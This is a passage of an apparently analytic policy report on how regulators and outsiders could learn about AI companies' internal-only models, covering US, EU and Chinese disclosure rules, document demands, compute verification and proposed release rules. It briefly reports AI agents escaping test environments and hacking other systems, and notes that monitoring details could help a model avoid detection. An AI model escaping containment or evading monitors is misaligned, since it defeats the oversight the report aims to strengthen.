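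The code also requires a detailed report on each model a company places on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must describe how the model is used to develop other models. Kwon and Casper say that for an internal-only model, regulators would mainly receive the general framework and reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should have to provide the detailed report too.

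### The laws side by side

The table shows what each law would require for the staff-only model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the company must tell | Summary of internal-use risk | Summary of internal-use risk | Summary of internal-use risk; evidence for the audit | Notice that the model exists; framework; perhaps a model report |
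| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; the auditor | The Commission and its AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule; audit yearly | Notice within two weeks |
| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
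| What the public sees | Framework; yearly anonymised incident data | Framework; yearly anonymised incident data | Framework; redacted audit; yearly anonymised incident data | Little about this model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

The European column applies if the AI Act covers the model. The law in these places would not guarantee that the public learned the model existed. Three American states would receive a summary of its risks, and the EU might receive a notice.

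The public also has few ways to check compliance. California's summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from public records which companies have filed them or what the summaries contain. The state's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and all three will combine and anonymise the incident data. A lawsuit by an attorney general would be more visible, but the two prominent American legal actions of October 2026, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation and a suit against OpenAI by eight states, relied on consumer-protection law.

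### Why internal models escape

Kwon and Casper examined the laws and bills of 2025, before Illinois acted, and identified three gaps in how they treat internal deployment.

**Unclear scope.** California and New York require a framework to explain how the company reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper treat this as the most important undefined boundary. It seems to matter somewhat less than they think, because the duty to send quarterly summaries depends on whether the company has made an assessment, not on extensive use. A company that decided its staff-only model was still an experiment, and so did not need assessing yet, would have nothing to summarise.

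A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on its own code and connect it to new tools throughout February. California and New York let the company decide which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's code calls for an update when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company still makes the first judgement. If twelve weekly updates each made a model 3% better, the company could call each one minor, even though the model would be 43% better overall.

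Regulators depend on companies for information about their models. They need to know that a model exists before they can decide whether a rule covers it or what to ask about it. New York's register identifies the companies to ask, but not the models those companies have. Officials also have no way to check the quarterly summaries, a problem that Illinois's auditors will partly solve from 2028.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This would reveal far more than a summary. But the bill has the same problem, because it enforces its rules by banning release. A company that ignored a request and kept its model internal would have little to fear. DLA Piper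 also cites the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, as a sign that Congress is considering independent audits. Latham & Watkins describes a June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary federal review of new frontier models.

Kwon and Casper set out two ways to decide when duties begin. The first is based on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it reach sensitive systems. This follows the risk closely, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. The second is a numerical threshold, such as the total computing power used to run the model. That is easier to verify, though it may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A threshold would probably work well for the hypothetical model, since hundreds of engineers using it every day would soon use a large amount of computing power.

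### What companies could report

Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of questions that a regulator could ask to get better reports. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside a company, even if customers can use it too, because a public model may run with far fewer restrictions when the company's own staff use it.

**Capabilities.** A company would explain how its internal models are related to its public ones, how they differ in important abilities, and how they score on a few tests of AI research and programming. Outsiders could then follow the pace of progress. If an internal model were a variant of a public one, they could also infer what safety training it had probably received. But competitors would also learn about the company's strategy and might speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and publishing some details after a short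 delay.

**Usage information** covers the tasks models do and how independently they work. It would help outsiders judge how much damage a mistake could do, since an error in a model that writes training data could spread to its successors. But it might show competitors a new way of using AI, or attract criticism of a company that leaves its models largely unsupervised. A public report could list general uses such as coding, while regulators receive the details.

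**Safety mitigations.** A company would describe how it monitors its models, whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and how the models perform on tests for misbehaviour. Outside experts could then find weaknesses, as a METR researcher did during three weeks at Anthropic. The same description could help an attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that companies can usually publish their methods for training a model to behave well safely, but should share the details of monitoring systems privately.

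Questions about governance include who may use a company's internal models, which uses it forbids and what happens when something goes wrong. The answers would show whether a small group controls a very powerful system. They would also reveal practices such as Anthropic's 24-hour testing period before it gave staff wide access to Mythos Preview. But companies might examine themselves less closely if they had to publish embarrassing findings, and might use a competitor's lower standards to excuse their own.

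Charnock and colleagues prioritize four disclosures: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safety measures it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The comparison with public models would most directly expose a hidden advance, and a company could provide it in a sentence without revealing how it built anything.

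They recommend a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A section in a system card would be less work, but it would be published only when a model is released, and the hypothetical model never is.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators could later compare a written claim with the facts. This argument is convincing for a public model, which customers will eventually test. But the facts about an internal model may never come out, and a company trying to hide a lead would have a fairly strong incentive to understate it. Such reports therefore need an auditor or evaluator to check them.

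### Employees who report a concern

A developer's employees are most likely to know that its report is false. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees for taking concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that raising a concern contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give the employee who raised one monthly updates on the investigation.

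This protection is narrow. It covers employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer using the staff-only model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken SB 53. Knowing only that the internal model is far better than anything on sale does not meet either condition. SB 53 also does not protect people who go to a journalist, as the sources in the November Axios report did.

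Illinois's law has similar protections, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the RAISE Act. In Europe, the independent experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter considered existing protection too limited when they finished in July 2025. They recommended that the AI Office create its own channel for reports about AI, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets.

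### Demanding documents

Authorities can also demand a company's records instead of waiting for a report, but they have to know enough to ask for them. In the three main episodes of late 2026, they were following up on incidents or a report that had already become public.

The FTC, which enforces American consumer-protection law, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *FTC demands Anthropic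 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

These demands could produce a lot of information about internal models, because an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and documents about the incident should describe it. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so a model that consumers don't use is relevant mainly if it harms them indirectly or the company has misled them about it. The FTC also generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the public might learn little even from a thorough investigation.

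The European Commission has powers better suited to uncovering undisclosed capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can request information, seek access to models and have models recalled. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. An investigation could therefore settle whether the Act covers models in internal use, which matters more for hidden capabilities than the facts of any one incident.

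The British case concerned METR's redacted report on Anthropic's speed-up. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic declined on 4 December, and Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

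Anthropic said it withheld the redacted material because publishing it could speed up other AI developers. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping it from the public, but said this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

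Byrne is right that an argument against publishing the report does not settle whether a committee should see it. The remaining worry is a leak, which becomes more likely as more people read the report. The committee could reduce that risk by accepting the terms Illinois will let developers impose on auditors, such as reading on the company's premises without taking notes. It would also need expert help, since researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

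Byrne's letter was a request, but the congressional subpoena that the journalist Kelsey Piper has called for would legally require the company to hand over documents. Congress could demand them without showing that a company had broken a law, so it would avoid the questions of scope that complicate the FTC's and the Commission's work. But a subpoena needs political support, and members of Congress could publish what they received. The companies' argument that disclosure helps rivals would then be stronger than it is against a confidential reading.

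### What a listed company owes its shareholders

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave it new duties. American listed companies must publish quarterly and annual reports, describe the main risks to their business, and discuss known trends likely to affect their results. None of these rules specifically requires an AI company to list its unreleased models or publish their test scores. The company would have to mention a staff-only model only if the model mattered enough to something it must report, for example because the model was about to change revenue or costs substantially.

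A company also has no general duty to tell investors everything they would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A company can be liable under that part if it leaves out a fact and the omission makes something it did say misleading. The rule would require Anthropic to be accurate if it told shareholders that its public models were the best it had, but would not force it to make that comparison.

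Securities law is also better at making companies disclose bad news than good news. Anthropic's chief executive knew of the Riemann proof before the company sold its shares, and the public learned of it the day after the sale. Investors who buy before good news have little reason to complain, because their shares are worth more when the news comes out. A hidden advance creates a legal risk for the company mainly when it is also bad news, for instance because it makes new regulation likely.

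Anthropic did disclose risks of that kind. Curi reports that in its filing for the listing, the company warned of disproportionate government scrutiny and said that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Anthropic also stated in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. That was more candid than the August risk report, perhaps because a company that has warned investors about a risk is harder to sue when it happens.

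The listing therefore seems to have made Anthropic somewhat more open about the consequences of its progress, but it did not require the company to disclose how capable its internal models were. Google's parent company has been listed since 2004, and outsiders still cannot tell from its financial filings how far Google's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

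## China and other states with opaque AI programmes

A Chinese company may have a strong model that officials know little about, officials may know of models that the public has never heard of, and the army may use systems that neither the companies nor their regulators see. Outsiders have good evidence about some of this and almost none about the rest. The disclosure laws of three American states hardly apply to a model that a company in Beijing trains and uses at home, so people often contrast American developers, which publish system cards and let in evaluators, with a Chinese programme that could conceal a major advance. This contrast overlooks the differences between Chinese companies, officials and the army.

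### Testing weights that anyone can download

Leading Chinese developers are more open than their American rivals in one respect. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with enough chips can run and test those models for as long as they like, without the company's permission or knowledge.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used these releases to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The method counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Nobody released a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best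 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The three-month figure is based on what people could download in early December, but Moonshot had caught up with Fable 5.1 somewhat sooner. It had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of that standard, since 24 October, 53 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's capability index built from hacking and security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores as of October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), a March model, and two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

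The American and British governments run their own tests. In April 2026, CAISI, the US federal body that evaluates AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

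| Source | Date | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

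Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

Models can also be strong in one area and weak in another. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how this unsettled American officials and executives, who had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. A week later, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models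 averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models in December on three simulated computer networks. It concluded that the lag had broadly held since July, because Mythos 5 dated from June.

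All these estimates compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. To compare the best models on each side, one would add the American internal-public gap to the public lag and subtract the Chinese one. If the public lag is three months and Anthropic's internal models are two months ahead of its public ones, as Brinton's reading of METR's chart implied for September, then

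true lag = 3 + 2 − g,

where g is the Chinese company's own internal-public gap in months. The company would have to be hiding a model five months ahead of its best public one just to draw level. The sum is rough, because it mixes two indexes. But nobody outside the Chinese companies has measured g, and downloading their public models doesn't help.

A company can also remove an ability before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points to a frank passage on how the company measured and deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing working attacks. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that everyone who tests the download is testing the weakened version, while Moonshot may still have the original.

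Chinese companies may stop publishing the weights of their best models, because they would have more to lose by publishing them if they took the lead. In September 2025, Alibaba already offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only as an online service.

### Estimating a data centre from orbit

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and chips give off heat that someone has to remove. The cooling equipment is often on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used this to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Together with Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a building-by-building record of the site, their account makes it possible to follow the calculation:

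1. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. A further group of near-identical buildings had so few cooling towers that they probably held no powerful AI chips.
2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running. Spinning fans leave coloured ghosts in the images, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. They also saw water vapour over a cooling tower and cars parked outside. Three buildings were working. The fourth had been finished but was still idle, which a local government notice in September supported.
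3. Companies in the area reportedly fill about 76% of their racks. This reduces 286 megawatts to about 217, of which the three working buildings account for 170.
4. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. The site therefore had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

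Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s. The estimate for Horinger is about 7% of that. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 13% of the Tennessee site if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Horinger would still be far smaller even if the image analysis were badly wrong.

Seven per cent of the largest site is still a lot of computing. If all of Horinger worked on one training run at 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws, in about five weeks. Colossus 2 could do the same in under three days. China's shortage of chips makes a secret run of that size slow and expensive but doesn't rule one out.

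Outsiders also have to find the right buildings. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found two other sites that might match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Outsiders cannot always date openings precisely either. One building at Horinger opened sometime between 12 May, when it was unfinished, and 18 August, when it was running. Nor can they tell from an image whether chips are training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

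The largest omission is the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*, this can reach the equivalent of about one million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. The machines' foreign owners can see who rents them more easily than satellites can, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power until it makes providers identify their customers. ChinaTalk also cautions that H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak speed, so equal totals can hide differences in how well the chips work together.

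Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Papers, tenders and leaks

Chinese developers often publish more about how they trained a model than American ones do. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, states that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that this took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Readers can check whether these numbers fit together. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

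6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek's stated chip time is believable, because it implies that each chip ran at about a third of its standard maximum speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. But the report covers only the successful run, and DeepSeek stated that its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A company could publish an accurate paper about one model while training a better one that it has not disclosed.

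Outsiders can learn about the Chinese military's AI programmes from its procurement notices. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Such notices identify suppliers and show what the military wants to buy, but they seldom show whether the product works. The military does not publish its most secret purchases.

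Tenders and planning documents also revealed a plan for 39 data centres, many of them in the Xinjiang region, with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules forbid China to buy. According to *Bloomberg*, as reported by Tom's Hardware, people familiar with American government investigations had not known about the Xinjiang projects and doubted that any network could smuggle so many chips. Officials may therefore miss a project even when public documents describe it, and the project may never get its chips.

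Leaks occur in China too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing power, its training methods and Huawei's chips in unusual detail. Like the American leaks, the transcript reached the public by luck, and outsiders had to judge which of Liang's claims were technically plausible.

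### What Chinese companies must tell their government

China regulated generative AI earlier than the American states did. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. Companies must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

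The company submits a self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The 2024 technical standard sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions, covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Officials can also try the service themselves.

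Most of the 31 risks concern what a model might output, including political content, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial rights. A regulator would learn from such a filing whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, but much less about whether the same model could find unknown flaws in software or speed up the company's research. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of human control, but it is guidance and creates no duty to report.

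The public can see a list of approved services giving each service's name, developer and region. The list had 302 entries at the end of 2024. The regulator does not publish the assessments.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The staff-only model from the discussion of American law would therefore need no filing in China either, and Chinese regulators would receive no equivalent of the notice that the EU may require within two weeks.

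The Chinese state has ways to learn about AI capabilities that developers do not disclose publicly. Officials can inspect registered services and demand explanations of their training data and algorithms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, and a company that refused an informal request would have few places to appeal. Senior officials had evidently noticed DeepSeek before most foreigners had, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day the company released its R1 reasoning model.

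Even so, the Chinese government may not know what DeepSeek has in development. Chinese officials, like American ones, cannot ask about a model they have never heard of, and a company may prefer to keep a promising project away from politicians. If Beijing does learn of an advance, foreigners are less likely to hear about it, because a Chinese official who published a letter like Liam Byrne's could not expect to stay in office.

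### How much Chinese developers volunteer

How Chinese and Western developers compare depends heavily on what is measured. On openness about data, training and use, DeepSeek and Alibaba were typical of a secretive industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26, compared with 35 for OpenAI, 31 for Meta and 14 for xAI.

In its winter 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, the same grade as Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D−. The gap between the top three companies and the rest was larger than the gap between the remaining American companies and the Chinese ones. In the previous edition, the institute acknowledged that its criteria reward voluntary self-governance, which is less common among Chinese firms and which they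 may think less necessary because the state already regulates them.

Chinese developers' practice changed during 2026. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly done so. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Z.ai therefore had good reason to be cautious. Moonshot followed in October with its account of weakening Kimi K3.1 Pro.

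Both statements came with a product launch. No major Chinese developer has published anything like Anthropic's risk reports, which covered a model the company did not plan to release, or let an outside evaluator examine its internal models and publish conclusions. The main difference between Chinese and American developers is in what they disclose about unreleased models. A few American companies have disclosed a little, mostly through METR. Outsiders can often learn more about a released Chinese system than a released American one.

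### Classified work in China and the United States

Chinese military researchers sometimes publish their work. In 2024 *Reuters* reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's leading research academy, who had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. The paper is evidence that the army wanted such tools, but it is poor evidence of how good its best ones were. Llama was far from the frontier by then, and scientists are most likely to publish work that their superiors consider harmless.

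The United States is similarly opaque to outsiders. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already described versions of Claude built for national-security customers to use on classified systems. The public therefore knows who the suppliers are, but the lists federal agencies publish of how they use AI leave out national-security systems, and outsiders cannot test models on classified networks.

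The United States and China differ mainly in oversight. American intelligence agencies and the armed forces answer to inspectors general and to congressional committees whose members can read classified material. China's army answers to the leadership of the Communist Party, and no independent legislature, court or press checks it. This difference matters a great deal to citizens of the two countries, but less to a foreign observer who wants to know what the other side has built.

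Democracies have hidden technical advances for a long time. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ did not disclose this work until 1997, but its advantage lasted only a few years because academics in the United States discovered the same ideas independently and published them from 1976.

Neither country's military seems likely to be training a model well ahead of its companies' best. The companies have most of the chips and researchers. A separate project would also need a site at least as large as Horinger, which satellites could find even if they could not show its purpose. A government can more easily get a hidden capability by using a company's unreleased model before anyone else. VandeHei's account of the NSA's examinations suggests that the American government has at least seen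 such models early. No comparable public evidence exists for China, though a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse its government early access.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a state hiding a large scientific programme that a treaty prohibited. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. The convention had no inspection system, so each state mostly had to rely on the others' assurances.

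The Soviet government expanded its programme around the time the treaty took effect. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the related military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this credible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not interview the families and map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. American intelligence had suspected a leak from the laboratory from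 the beginning, but the cause had remained in dispute even though dozens of people had died.

In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part and declared no weapons programme. The declarations gave other governments a list of sites but no way to find out what happened there.

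The Soviet biological weapons programme had stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it from the inside. Britain and the United States put his account to the Soviet leadership and obtained visits to four sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and gave misleading explanations, but the visitors knew what to look for and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines. A second senior official, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that year.

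The declarations failed because nobody could check them, and the Soviet Union faced no penalty for a false one. China's present filings about AI are weaker still, since they go only to its own government. California's quarterly summaries cannot be checked either, though they come from companies rather than a state. The visits of 1991 also show how much inspectors depend on insiders, because a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. Similarly, a visitor to a data centre would see identical racks whether the chips were running a chatbot or training its secret successor.

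AI differs from Biopreparat in several ways that make long concealment harder. No treaty forbids China or the United States from building powerful AI, so neither has a violation to hide. AI companies also have customers to impress, which Biopreparat did not. Frontier AI requires far more resources than a biological weapon, including a great deal of electricity and advanced chips that only a handful of factories can make.

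If AI models' abilities double every few months, a state could gain a great deal by hiding an advance for half a year. A detection method that took even two years to work would then be useless. A model is also a file, so a government that feared an inspection could copy it to another building in minutes, whereas the Soviet Union had to scrub laboratories and move equipment.

### Checks that do not depend on a state's honesty

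*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the proposed checks by how much cooperation each one needs. Some need almost none, such as studying satellite images, measuring heat and power use, following customs records and bank transfers, and listening to defectors. Epoch's work on Horinger shows how much researchers can learn from commercial images and public records alone.

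Chip supply is the most useful thing to count, because it limits what a state could be hiding. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory in 2028 as China will make that year, its chips would supply only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia's. China could have more than this, since it can also smuggle finished chips and rent chips abroad. But outsiders don't have even a rough upper limit for the abilities of an unreleased model.

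Chips could also report where they are. In one design, a trusted computer sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built in by its maker. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. This would help to find smuggled Nvidia chips, provided that nobody extracts their keys, but it would not cover Huawei's chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips already contained tracking features or back doors.

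Other checks require a state's consent but don't rely on its honesty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one for training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would give an inspector a record of the whole run, and the inspector would pick out some chips and repeat short stretches of the training. If the results matched the stored fingerprints, the record would be genuine, because the fingerprints would not fit if the developer had used the chips for something else. The scheme depends on a reliable count of the chips, since inspectors would have to know where they were.

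A developer would not have to publish its methods under an inspection scheme, and a government could let inspectors use sealed equipment to protect commercial secrets. This partly answers the objection that disclosure helps rivals. But engineers have not yet built such a system that two hostile governments would trust, and each would suspect the other of tampering with the equipment.

Checks on computing power would be much better at detecting a very large training run than a better method. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, and no satellite could have detected the difference. A Chinese or American team that found the next improvement of that kind could apply it on chips that inspectors had already counted. Another government would need an insider willing to talk to learn about it, as it did in 1989.

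## The proposal to tie internal use to public release

Some writers on AI want a rule that would let a company use a new model to build the next one only after the public had been able to use the new model too. Outsiders could then use the model itself, whereas laws and evaluators mostly give them a description of an internal model.

### From a waiting period to a release rule

The idea grew out of a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the terms quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

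Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the proposal as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If Claude needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the delays would total only twelve weeks.

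A wait delays a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose that model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company makes 102 days' worth of unaided progress instead of 120. The difference equals nine days' work with the new model, and the company loses time again with each later model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other.

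Amodei's rule would let a company keep a model secret for good and still use it for research once the wait was over. On 2 December 2026, Patel proposed an amendment that would prevent this by requiring the company to deploy the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Brinton had suggested a simpler version on 24 November, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research, with no further wait. Brinton did not expect this to slow AI enough by itself, but thought it would preserve the companies' revenue and America's lead over China.

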